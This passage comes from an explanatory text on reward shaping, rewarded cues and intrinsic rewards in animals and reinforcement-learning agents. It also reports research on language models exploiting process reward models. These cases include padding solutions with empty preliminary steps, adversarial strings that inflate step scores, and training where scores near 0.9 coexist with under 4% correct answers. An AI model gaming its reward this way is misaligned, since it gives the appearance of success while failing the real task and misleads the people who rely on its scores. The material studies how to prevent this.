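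Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng also found that customers bought coffee more often as they got closer to the free cup. An agent that discounts later rewards might do the same. But discounting doesn't explain the effect of the bonus stamps, since both groups had to buy the same number of coffees to earn the reward. After five coffees, customers in both groups had five to go, although the cards with bonus stamps were 58% full and the others 50%.

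The two stamps are like a lamp that someone has turned on with the button, because stamps usually show that a customer has made progress, but these two appeared without any purchases. Unlike the agent at the gate, the customers weren't missing any facts. They could count the empty spaces, which was a more accurate measure, but they seem to have responded to how full the card looked. It is hard to tell from how quickly people bought coffee whether the fuller card made the free coffee seem closer or made filling the card more satisfying in itself.

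### Pictures that mark a goal as reached

The stamps drew on people's experience of loyalty cards, but a cue can also guide learning the first time it appears if someone has explained what it means. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) had people learn from abstract pictures that had never preceded a reward. The pictures could take the place of rewards, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine. Activity in prefrontal areas involved in keeping a goal in mind seemed to help shape these signals.

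Molinaro and Collins reproduced the main finding with a slightly different task in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*. Volunteers had to learn which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks, a correct answer produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, each trial began with two abstract patterns, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a correct answer then produced the goal pattern without its label.

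People chose correctly 79% of the time with points and 65% of the time when the goal pattern changed on every trial, both far better than the 33% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, the goal pattern stayed the same throughout, and accuracy was 76%, compared with 79% with points.

These patterns were closer to rewarded cues. They were not conditioned reinforcers in the usual sense, because they had not gained their value by coming before reward. Molinaro and Collins describe people as setting up a temporary reward function that gives a pattern value because it matches the current goal.

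The patterns may also have worked purely as information. A goal pattern and a "+1" both show that the key was correct, so someone who only wanted to know the right key could learn equally well from either. The extra effort of remembering a new goal on each trial explains much of the 14-point gap in the first experiment, but not why a small gap remained when the pattern never changed. People rated the goal patterns as less rewarding than points, and Molinaro and Collins suggest that this also slowed learning. That is a reasonable explanation, but people may also have learned more slowly because they have far less practice at recognising a new pattern than at reading "+1".

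In a follow-up, *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) varied the number of goal patterns in a block from one to four. Each trial still had only one goal, and people recognised it about equally well regardless of the number in the block, but they learned less as that number increased. In another experiment, every block had the same number of goal pictures. People learned better when the goals followed a simple rule, such as "all filled shapes", than when they had to consider shape, colour and filling together. Molinaro and Collins think that people gradually replace a list of goals with a short rule for recognising success, which leaves more working memory free for learning.

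### Reading expected success from a language model

Researchers have to infer people's beliefs about progress from their behavior, but with a language model they can also look at the numbers inside the model while it works on a problem. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) investigated whether these numbers contain an estimate of how likely the model is to succeed.

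A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. At each token, every layer of the model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers use. Xu and colleagues call each position in this list a neuron. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the final answer will be correct.

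To estimate this value, Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that takes a hidden state and outputs a number. They updated the probe at every token with the TD rule and left the language model unchanged. They then kept only the neurons to which the probe gave the most weight, which they call "value neurons". Less than 1% of the neurons were enough to predict success about as well as the whole hidden state.

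The probe's accuracy score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before the models began to answer, the probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52. But question length alone gave 0.62, and for one model it beat the probe on both sets, so at this stage the probe may mostly be detecting how hard a question looks. By the last token of the answer, the probe's score was mostly above 0.8.

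To measure changes in expected success, Xu and colleagues divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If two of eight attempts succeed before a paragraph and six of eight after it, the paragraph has raised the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75, and the prediction error is about +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the model's hidden states. They call the neurons this probe relied on "dopamine neurons" and show examples of one whose activity peaks when the model takes a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

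The average results are weaker than the examples suggest. The correlation between predicted and measured errors, averaged across one model's layers, was only 0.28, even though Xu and colleagues used only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. When they included changes as small as 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.15. Using the second probe to pick each next step from four options still helped. Three models solved an average of 72% of a set of maths problems this way, compared with 66% when the steps were picked at random.

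Xu and colleagues tested whether a small model trained by reinforcement learning needs its value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero, one layer at a time. The share of maths problems it solved fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. They also tested the model's recall of facts with the value neurons switched off in one of these layers, and it hardly changed.

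This suggests that the neurons matter for reasoning, but not that the model uses them as estimates of success, because removing any part that a calculation needs would also make the model fail. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A probe might pick different neurons when given different samples of answers, and some of the neurons it picks may simply have unusually large values, which could make switching them off especially disruptive. They have also not tested models with more than 32 billion parameters.

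Whether these estimates count as a belief about progress depends partly on the definition of belief. A belief state assigns probabilities to possible situations, while the first probe gives only a single expected reward. A value of 0.5 might mean that the model has probably made a mistake on an easy problem, or that it has made none but the hardest step is still to come. These situations call for different actions, and the probe's output alone doesn't distinguish them.

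A belief should also affect what the model does. To test this, researchers could raise or lower the estimate without switching the neurons off, and see whether the model checks its work more or stops sooner. Xu and colleagues suggest this kind of steering as a next step. Researchers could also plant a false sign of progress in the model's working, such as a line stating that the answer has passed a check. The estimate ought to rise if the line seems to come from a reliable checker. If it rose just as much when the model had written the line itself without checking anything, the estimate would be wrong in the same way as the cached value of the lamp.

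## Adding cue rewards without changing the best policy

Bonus stamps and goal pictures can keep people working towards a reward that is still far off. Designers of artificial agents often add rewards for cues and subgoals for a similar reason, because the reward they really care about is too rare to learn from. Suppose the figure in the maze has four possible moves, and only one sequence of ten moves takes it to the chest before time runs out. An agent that moves at random will find that sequence about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Until then every reward and every value estimate is 0, so every TD error is 0 and the agent learns nothing. A small reward along the way gives it something to learn from much sooner. Researchers call this reward shaping. (Agents can also generate extra rewards for themselves, for example for visiting new places.)

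### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal. At first, the agent earned reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away. It ended up riding in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned reward again on every lap.

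Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a short row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move toward the goal gives an extra 3. A move forward therefore gains 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can eventually collect more than 100 this way.

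Discounting limits what a loop can earn, but not always by enough. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and there is a coloured tile next to the agent's starting square. The chest is ten steps away in the other direction, and one more step opens it, pays 1 and ends the episode. The designer has noticed that good routes often pass coloured tiles, and adds a reward of 0.1 each time the agent steps onto one. Going straight to the chest is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Stepping on and off the tile for ever is worth

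0.1 + 0.95² × 0.1 + 0.95⁴ × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 1.03

An agent that learns this task perfectly will never open the chest.

The designer could make the bonus smaller. In this maze, the chest would be the better choice with any bonus below about 0.058. But the limit would drop to 0.035 if the chest were twenty steps away. A designer who doesn't know the way to the chest can't calculate the limit in advance.

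### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this problem whatever its size. The designer gives every state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. (Φ is the Greek letter phi.) Each time the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it gets the usual reward plus

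*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The agent gains reward when its potential rises and loses reward when its potential falls. Ng and colleagues proved that exactly the same policies are best with or without this extra reward.

One can prove this by adding up the extra rewards. Over three steps, with each step's reward discounted as usual, they come to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)]

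The first bracket contains +γΦ(*s*₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(*s*₁), so the two cancel. The terms for *s*₂ cancel in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After *n* steps, the shaped return *G′* and the original return *G* are related by

*G′* = *G* + γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) shrinks to 0. The only difference left is Φ(*s*₀), the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and the ranking of the others doesn't change. For the same reason, a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original task.

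Now suppose the tile has a potential of 0.1/0.95, about 0.105, and every other square has a potential of 0. Stepping onto the tile gives a reward of 0.95 × 0.105 = 0.1, as before. Stepping off it gives 0 − 0.105 = −0.105. This second reward comes one step later, so its value at the start of the loop is 0.95 × −0.105 = −0.1. The loop's total reward is therefore exactly 0, however often the agent repeats it.

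| What the agent does | Value with a plain bonus of 0.1 | Value with a potential on the tile |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on and off the tile for ever | 1.03 | 0 |
| Steps on and off once, then opens the chest | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Goes straight to the chest | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Steps onto the tile and stays there | 0.10 | 0 |

The agent also gains nothing in the end by staying on the tile. It loses about 0.005 on every step there, because γΦ is slightly less than Φ, and these losses gradually cancel the 0.1 it gained by stepping on.

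The discount factor in the bonus has to match the one the agent uses. An easy mistake is to leave out the γ and use the plain difference Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) as the bonus. If the tile then had a potential of 2, each round trip would earn 2 − 0.95 × 2 = 0.1, and the loop would again be worth 1.03.

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus on transitions that can't be written as a difference in potential, there is some task in which it makes the best policy worse. Potential-based bonuses are therefore the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about the task. Knowing the task gives the designer more freedom. For example, the bonus of 0.1 for picking up a key in a maze of unlocked chests was not potential-based, but it did no harm because fetching the key lost the agent more reward than the bonus added. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to the full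 set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

The theorem leaves open which potential to choose. In one of the original experiments, as Klassen describes them, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. There was no discounting, and every step cost 1. The potential was minus a rough estimate of the number of steps left:

Φ(*s*) = −*t* × (5 − *n* − 0.5) / 5

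Here *t* is the estimated number of steps for the whole trip and *n* is the number of flags collected so far. If *t* is 50, each flag raises the potential by 10, so picking one up earns a bonus of 10. The agent can't collect the same bonus twice, because the state records which flags it already has. Agents learned faster with this potential than without it, even though the estimate crudely treats the flags as evenly spaced.

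### When an episode ends

In a task that ends, the term γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) doesn't shrink to 0. It depends on where the agent finishes, which the agent can influence.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with a potential of 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the first exit is worth 950 after shaping and the second is worth 100 + 9.5 = 109.5, so the agent learns to take the exit with no reward. This happens for any γ above about 0.1.

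Grześ solves this by setting the potential of the final state to 0. The first exit is then worth 0 and the second 100, as before shaping. In earlier work he had suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that isn't enough, because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier.

The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. Suppose the designer stops the tile maze after five steps. An agent that has been stepping on and off the tile will then be standing on it, with a gain of 0.95⁵ × 0.105, or about 0.08, that stepping off would have cancelled. If the designer sets the potential of the last state to 0, the final step onto the tile adds no reward and the total is 0 again. The tile can keep its usual potential at all other times.

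Klassen's version of the bicycle problem seems to break this rule, since its goal has a potential of 9. This doesn't change the best policy, because episodes can end only at the goal, so every route gets the same 9. Ng and colleagues require that, if there is no discounting, the agent is certain to reach an end state whatever policy it follows. Otherwise the total reward could grow without limit.

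### A bonus that works like an expectation

A designer can get the same effect without adding any reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that use Q-learning. This method moves the stored value of each action towards the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best next action. The first agent starts with all its action values at 0 and receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but starts with every action in state *s* valued at Φ(*s*).

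In the tile maze, the first agent earns 0.1 for stepping onto the tile, so its error is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0 − 0 = 0.1. The second agent earns nothing but already values the tile at 0.105, so its error is 0 + 0.95 × 0.105 − 0 = 0.1. When they step off, the first agent gets a shaping reward of −0.105, which makes its error −0.105. The second agent has the same error because it valued the tile at 0.105 and got nothing.

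Wiewiora proved that this always happens. If the two agents have the same experiences, their stored values change by the same amounts. The second agent's values are higher by Φ(*s*) for every action in state *s*, but this doesn't affect its choices as long as they depend only on the differences between the actions' values. Most common rules for choosing actions meet this condition, including always picking the best action and picking it most of the time.

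The potential of a tile therefore works like an initial guess about how much reward the tile leads to, much as a rat expects food to follow a light. Experience corrects this guess, but it never removes a plain bonus of 0.1, which is more like the food itself.

The comparison also shows why a poorly chosen potential can greatly slow learning, even though the best policy stays the same. If an agent's initial values are too low, the time it needs to find the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In tasks without randomness, initial values that are too high avoid this, because the agent lowers its value for each action it tries and moves on to the ones it hasn't tried.

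Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values instead of adding shaping rewards when an agent keeps its values in a table. Shaping rewards may still be useful when there are too many states for a table, because it isn't obvious how to give a neural network the right initial value for every state.

### The critic as a shaping reward

The most natural potential is the value function itself, since it measures how much reward the agent can expect from each state. With Φ = *V*, the reward plus the shaping bonus is

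*r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

which is the TD error. An actor–critic agent therefore already trains its actor on a shaped reward, with the critic's estimates as the potential. These estimates change as the critic learns, but Grześ notes that potentials may change during training under fairly mild conditions.

In the key maze, standing in front of the door had a value of 0.33. Opening the door and seeing a key gives a TD error of 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.33 = 0.33, as if seeing the key were itself a reward. Finding no key gives −0.33. The two outcomes are equally likely, so opening the door earns 0 on average. Whenever the potential equals the true value of the best policy, the best action in every state earns 0 on average and every worse action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead to choose well.

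The TD errors from the rat's light also cancel out. Turning the light on gave an error of 0.9. When it goes off without food, the error is −1, or −0.9 after discounting by one step. Turning the light on and waiting for it to go off is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

Yet the actor–critic rat did learn to press the lever, because its actor doesn't add up the errors. It credits each action only with the error that immediately follows, so pressing gets the full +0.9, while the −1 counts against whatever the rat was doing when the light went off. The theorem covers agents that maximise the sum of their shaped rewards, but this actor follows one error at a time and so depends on the critic's values being right. The critic's value for the light was wrong until the light had gone off without food a few times.

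### Rewarding steps of reasoning

Rare rewards also make it hard to train language models to solve maths problems. The simplest reward depends only on the final answer, so the model gets a single number for a solution that may contain dozens of steps. Developers have therefore trained separate models, called process reward models, to score each step. PRM800K, a widely used training dataset for these models, contains human judgements of whether individual steps are correct.

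Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step should earn reward for progress, whether or not the step is correct. They define progress as the chance of reaching the right answer after the step minus the chance before it. This is a difference in potential with γ = 1. Xu and colleagues estimated the same quantity for paragraphs when they looked for "dopamine neurons" in language models.

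Scoring a step instead by the chance of success after it mixes up how good the step was with how good the position already was. In one of Setlur and colleagues' examples, one step lowers the chance by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. A search that keeps only the positions with the highest chance of success would keep the first step and drop the second.

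If the progress reward is based on the chance of success of the model in training, it adds nothing, because ordinary training already credits each step with how much it improves that model's expected result. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a second model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point.

The prover should be neither too strong nor too weak. Suppose a step raises the original model's chance of success from 5% to 10%. A prover that gets four attempts from each point, and succeeds if any of them is right, goes from 18.5% to 34.4%, so the measured progress is about 0.16 instead of 0.05. A prover with 100 attempts goes from 99.4% to almost 100%, so the step makes little difference. A very weak prover fails both before and after the step. A prover somewhat weaker than the original model can still improve it.

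Progress rewards of this kind should cancel out over a whole solution. If a step were also credited with all the progress after it, its total would be the final result (1 or 0) minus the prover's estimate before the step, and the model would learn much the same as from checking the answer. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own progress, in addition to the credit for the final answer. The prover's estimates then affect what the model learns, but Ng and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies. A step might help the prover without helping the model, so Setlur and colleagues look for provers whose estimates of steps agree reasonably well with the model's own.

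They tested the method on Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Compared with training on final answers alone, it used training samples five to six times as efficiently and improved accuracy by more than 6%. Earlier automatic step scores had improved accuracy by only 1–2%.

### How models exploit step rewards

Most process reward models score how good a step looks, and adding up these scores in training has the same weakness as the plain bonus on the tile. When Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models this way in *Stop Summation*, training collapsed almost immediately because the models learned to write introductory thoughts without solving the problem.

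In one of their examples, a solution had three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six steps of working, some of them wrong. The first step's credit was the sum of all nine scores, 2.54, although the final answer was wrong. The second and third steps also got positive credit, while the six steps of working got negative credit. Training therefore made the model more likely to write the preliminary thoughts and less likely to write any working.

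Cheng and colleagues credit each step with the lowest score from that point on, instead of the sum. Steps after the worst one get no credit. If every step scores 0.5, a solution is worth 0.5 whether it has five steps or fifty, so adding steps doesn't raise its value. In the same example, this method gave all nine steps negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step. With this change, models trained on step scores alone did about as well as models trained on checked answers, in about 30% as many training steps.

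Taking the minimum stops models from gaining by adding steps, but it doesn't give them a reason to attempt the problem. An empty remark with no mistakes can have a higher minimum score than a serious attempt with one error. Cheng and colleagues saw answers with only one step or none, and had to make further changes to prevent them.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that models can also exploit the scores themselves. They tested process reward models from two families, Skywork and Qwen. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success, so Tiwari and colleagues used the score of the last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so they used the lowest score.

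In one test, they searched for strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. Adding 100 tokens raised the average score given by the smaller Skywork model from 0.24 to 0.95. The strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and they also worked on problems not used in the search. The method was much less effective on the larger Skywork model. It failed on the Qwen model, apparently because one very good step can't raise the minimum step score.

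They then trained a small language model on competition problems, using only the step scores as reward. The scores rose above 0.9, while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the increase to changes in style. When Skywork gave the scores, the language model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. When Qwen gave them, it learned to write very little, and so made few errors, much like the one-step answers that Cheng and colleagues saw. The low accuracy isn't surprising, because the problems were hard for a model of this size, but it is worrying that the scores rose nearly to the maximum without the answers getting much better.

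Rewarding changes in these scores would not have prevented this. The changes add up to the last score minus the first, so training with no other reward still favors ending on a high score. Grześ removes the last score from this sum by setting the final potential to 0, but then some other reward has to indicate whether the answer is right. Ng and colleagues' theorem guarantees that adding changes in potential to the reward preserves the best policy for the original reward, so it does not help when the estimate has replaced that reward.

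Several of the more promising fixes therefore bring back a check on the result. Cheng and colleagues' best model, trained with 10% of rewards based on checked answers, solved an average of 53.3% of the problems on five maths benchmarks. But their checker sometimes accepted long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training on these could ruin a model within five updates.

Other methods change how or when the step scores count. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Cooper, which keeps training the reward model alongside the language model, leaving less time to exploit any one flaw in the reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, which trains models to write code and rewards their reasoning only if the program works. But if two programs both work, the model can still earn more for the one whose reasoning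 merely looks better.

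## Agents that generate their own rewards

In the cases so far, a designer or a separate scoring model supplied every extra reward. Agents can also generate reward internally, in two different ways. An agent may use a reward function learned from past reward. For example, it might reward itself for picking up keys because keys have tended to lead to chests. Or it may reward itself for finding something new, being surprised or getting better at predicting, none of which requires any past reward. We call the first kind a "learned reward" and the second a "novelty bonus".

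Researchers often call both conditioned reinforcers and the rewards of exploring and playing "intrinsic rewards", which makes them easy to confuse. But as Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, a wide body of data shows that animals' motivation to explore and play doesn't come from a past association with food. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the reward a rat gets from exploring a new corner of its cage as a primary reward rather than a conditioned reinforcer. Evolution probably built in this reward because exploring helped animals reproduce.

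### Searching for the best reward

Evolution may build rewards into animals. Singh and colleagues showed that rewarding only what helps an animal reproduce can be a poor choice when the animal has limited time to learn.

They call the task of finding a better choice the optimal reward problem. It involves an agent with a fixed way of learning, a range of environments, a set of candidate reward functions and an outside measure of success, called fitness. The agent spends a whole life in one environment *E*, learning from one candidate reward function *r*. This produces a history *h*, a record of everything that happened, and the fitness function *F* gives the history a score. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score over all the environments:

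*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

The agent itself learns only from *r* and never sees its fitness.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lived in a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. Within each life, food stayed in one corner and water in another, but the corners differed from one life to the next. Eating stopped the animal's hunger for one step. Drinking stopped its thirst for about ten steps on average, and it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Fitness was the number of steps on which the animal wasn't hungry, so drinking didn't increase it directly.

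Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The animals learned by Q-learning over lives of 75,000 steps. The best reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst. The best penalty was an extra 0.04 per step when a hungry animal was also thirsty. A function that rewarded the animal only for not being hungry, and gave 0 otherwise, performed very badly.

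The penalty probably helps because it makes drinking beneficial immediately. A drink spares a hungry animal about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 in penalties before it gets thirsty again. Without the penalty, an animal learns the value of water only through the food it eats later, often in another room. But some reward functions made not being thirsty so rewarding that the animals drank far more and had low fitness.

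Given unlimited time, Q-learning would also find the best policy for the fitness-based reward. The thirst penalty makes up for the animal's limits. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, mainly argues that internal rewards can do this for limited agents in general. Unlike potential-based shaping, an optimal reward function may change which policy is best, if the limited agent does better as a result.

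Relief from thirst is a rewarded cue here, but no individual animal learned to find it rewarding. The search found this reward over thousands of lives, and each animal had its reward function from the start, so Singh and colleagues call even this reward primary. It counts as learned only if we include what happened in earlier lives.

### Learning a reward function by gradient

When the reward function is a neural network with thousands of parameters, there are too many candidates to try them all. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) shows how an agent can instead improve its internal reward function gradually while learning a task.

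Their agent has a policy with adjustable numbers θ (theta) and an internal reward function with adjustable numbers η (eta). The gradient, ∇, shows how much a quantity changes when these numbers change slightly. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It plays with its current policy and records its states, actions and task rewards.
2. It adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the task reward and the internal reward. This gives new numbers θ′.
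3. It calculates how a slight change in η would have changed θ′. This is ∇η θ′.
4. It estimates how a slight change in θ′ would affect the task reward alone, *J*. This is ∇θ′ *J*. To avoid playing again, it reuses the recorded actions and corrects for how likely the new policy is to choose them.
5. It multiplies the two, ∇η *J* = ∇θ′ *J* × ∇η θ′, and moves η a small step in the direction that increases the task reward.

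Suppose an agent picks up a key with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and gives itself an internal reward η for doing so. Both θ and η start at 0, so the probability is 0.5. The agent picks up the key, opens a chest and earns a task reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each extra unit of internal reward would have raised the updated parameter, θ′, by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Judging by this one episode, raising θ′ increases the task reward at a rate of about 0.5 per unit. The gradient for η is therefore 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and if the agent adds all of it to η, the key's internal reward rises from 0 to 0.025. If the task reward had been −1, the internal reward would have fallen to −0.025.

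The key becomes a rewarded cue because a stronger attraction to it would have increased the task reward. A TD update would instead raise the key's value simply because reward followed it.

Zheng and colleagues added the method to a standard agent and tested it on 15 Atari video games. Scores improved on all of them, and by more than 10% on nine. The comparison favors the method, because the team tried several settings for its new parts and plotted the best results, while the standard agent kept its usual settings. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) lists the need for careful tuning as a drawback.

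They also trained simulated bodies to move, giving the task reward only every 20 steps. Adding the internal reward improved performance on four of five tasks and reduced it on the fifth. In another test, the policy learned from the internal reward alone. It did about as well on three tasks, better on one and worse on one. The internal reward function evidently contained much of the information the agent needed for the task.

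### Passing a reward on to new agents

The 2018 method learned a separate reward function for each agent and task. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) returned to the idea of learning one reward function across many agents' lives. Each agent starts with a random policy and lives through many episodes, learning only from the internal reward. When its life ends, the next agent inherits the reward function but not the policy. The reward function is a network that takes the agent's whole history as input, so it can give different rewards for the same action early and late in life.

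The program is trained to maximize the task reward over an agent's entire life. A life can include thousands of policy updates, which is too many to trace back through, so the program traces the effects of the internal reward through a limited number of them. It then uses a value function to estimate the task reward for the rest of the life.

One of their tests closely resembles the key maze. An agent has to collect a key, which earns nothing, before it can open one of three boxes. The boxes' rewards stay the same within a life but differ between lives, and one box always has a negative reward. Agents that learned from the task reward alone never learned to open a box. Agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy, because that reward encouraged them to fetch the key. This doesn't show that they learned faster overall, since their reward function had already been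 trained over many earlier lives, while the other agents started from nothing.

When the rewards of two objects swapped every 250 episodes, the reward function began to penalise the agent's current favourite a few episodes before each swap. The agent's behaviour became less fixed, and it adapted quickly.

Agents can share knowledge more directly by passing on a policy. In the standard tests, one method that did this outperformed the learned reward because its agents already knew how to get around. But when Zheng and colleagues reversed the effects of the movement actions, agents with inherited policies did badly, while new agents could still learn from the inherited reward. The reward also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves and for agents that used Q-learning. It depends on what happens to the agent, not on which action caused it, so a key stays rewarding even if the agent has to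 learn a new way to reach it.

### When the caregiver leaves

An agent can also learn a reward function from someone who rewards it directly. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models a child who learns from a caregiver's praise and later has to manage alone.

The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and one green square. The layout changes at the start of each 20-step episode and each time the agent reaches the green square. The agent loses 0.045 in reward for moving forward and nothing for turning, and the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 when it reaches the green square. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver leaves.

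An ordinary agent's performance then quickly dropped to zero, which was sensible given the rewards that remained. With the caregiver present, reaching a green square four steps ahead earned 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. Without the caregiver, the same trip earned −0.18, while standing still earned 0.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent an internalised social reward model. This is a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the caregiver's reward for that step. The agent stores the rewards it receives and uses them to train the model. Most steps earn no reward, so it balances each training batch to include enough of the rare rewards. Its total reward is

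*U* = *R*ₑ + *P* × *R*ₛ + (1 − *P*) × *R*ᵢ

*R*ₑ is the cost of moving, *R*ₛ is the caregiver's reward and *R*ᵢ is the model's prediction. *P* is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards.

With this model, the agent kept reaching green squares as often, on average over ten runs, as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. Unlike a value function, the model learns only the reward for the current step, so it should reward arriving at the green square but not at the squares on the way there.

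An agent that stopped learning when the caregiver left would also have kept its behaviour. To show that the internal reward does more than preserve behaviour, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Agents that learned from the internal reward for another 6,000 episodes did better than agents whose policies no longer changed. They also did not do significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's reward, though a small difference would be hard to detect with only ten runs.

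The same approach worked when the caregiver rewarded helping. The agent had to move a boulder so that another character could reach the green square, and the caregiver rewarded the agent only when that character arrived. The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. Agents with the internal model kept helping, while those without it stopped.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver would naturally reward the agent as soon as it moved the boulder. The agent might then learn that moving boulders is the goal. An internal model trained this way could reward the agent for moving a boulder that was not in anyone's path. Therefore, either the person who rewards a useful step needs to convey why it is useful, or the learner has to work it out.

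Internalisation failed when the model had too little experience. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on one twelfth of the data, and after the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while it reached fewer green squares. In the example they show, it went round in loops. The bicycle circled because of a bonus that a designer had chosen, but here the mistake was in the agent's own copy of the reward. (Language models that learn from a reward model trained on human choices face a similar risk.)

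The copy doesn't fade, because nothing corrects it once the caregiver has gone. Other agents keep updating their internal reward. Ward (2016), in *A Threshold-based Scheme for Reinforcement Learning in Neural Networks*, built a network that moves a target to the centre of a 3 by 3 grid and receives reward only there. At first the network could not learn the two moves needed from a corner. Ward then added an output that predicts reward, and treated a strong enough prediction as a reward. The network learns to predict 95% of the reward or prediction one step later, so its prediction is 0.95 for a target beside the centre and about 0.90 for one in a corner. With this output, the network could move targets from the corners to the centre.

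Ward's program outputs a value estimate and uses it as a reward. He warns that without the 5% reduction at each step, the agent could get stuck repeating an action that earned only predicted reward. If the real reward stops, the predictions weaken and the behaviour eventually becomes random, much as a light loses its power to reinforce behaviour when food no longer follows it.

### Learning from someone else's mistakes

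Some dangers are too serious to learn about by trial and error. Children can learn to fear something after seeing a parent fear it, a process psychologists call vicarious conditioning. In *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026) gave artificial agents a reward based on this idea.

Before training, a network learns from 26 short demonstrations of good or bad behaviour, or 26 of each. Each demonstration consists of three consecutive observations and a number *v*, which is positive if the outcome was good and negative if it was bad. The network gets no information about the demonstrator's actions or reward function. It stores the demonstrations in memory, and its connections do not change after that.

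While the agent learns its task, the network compares the agent's latest observations with those in memory. It then estimates the probability *p* that the agent is behaving as in the good or bad demonstrations:

Internal reward = *v* × *p* if *p* is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The agent adds this, multiplied by a weight, to the task reward. The threshold keeps weak resemblances from producing any reward.

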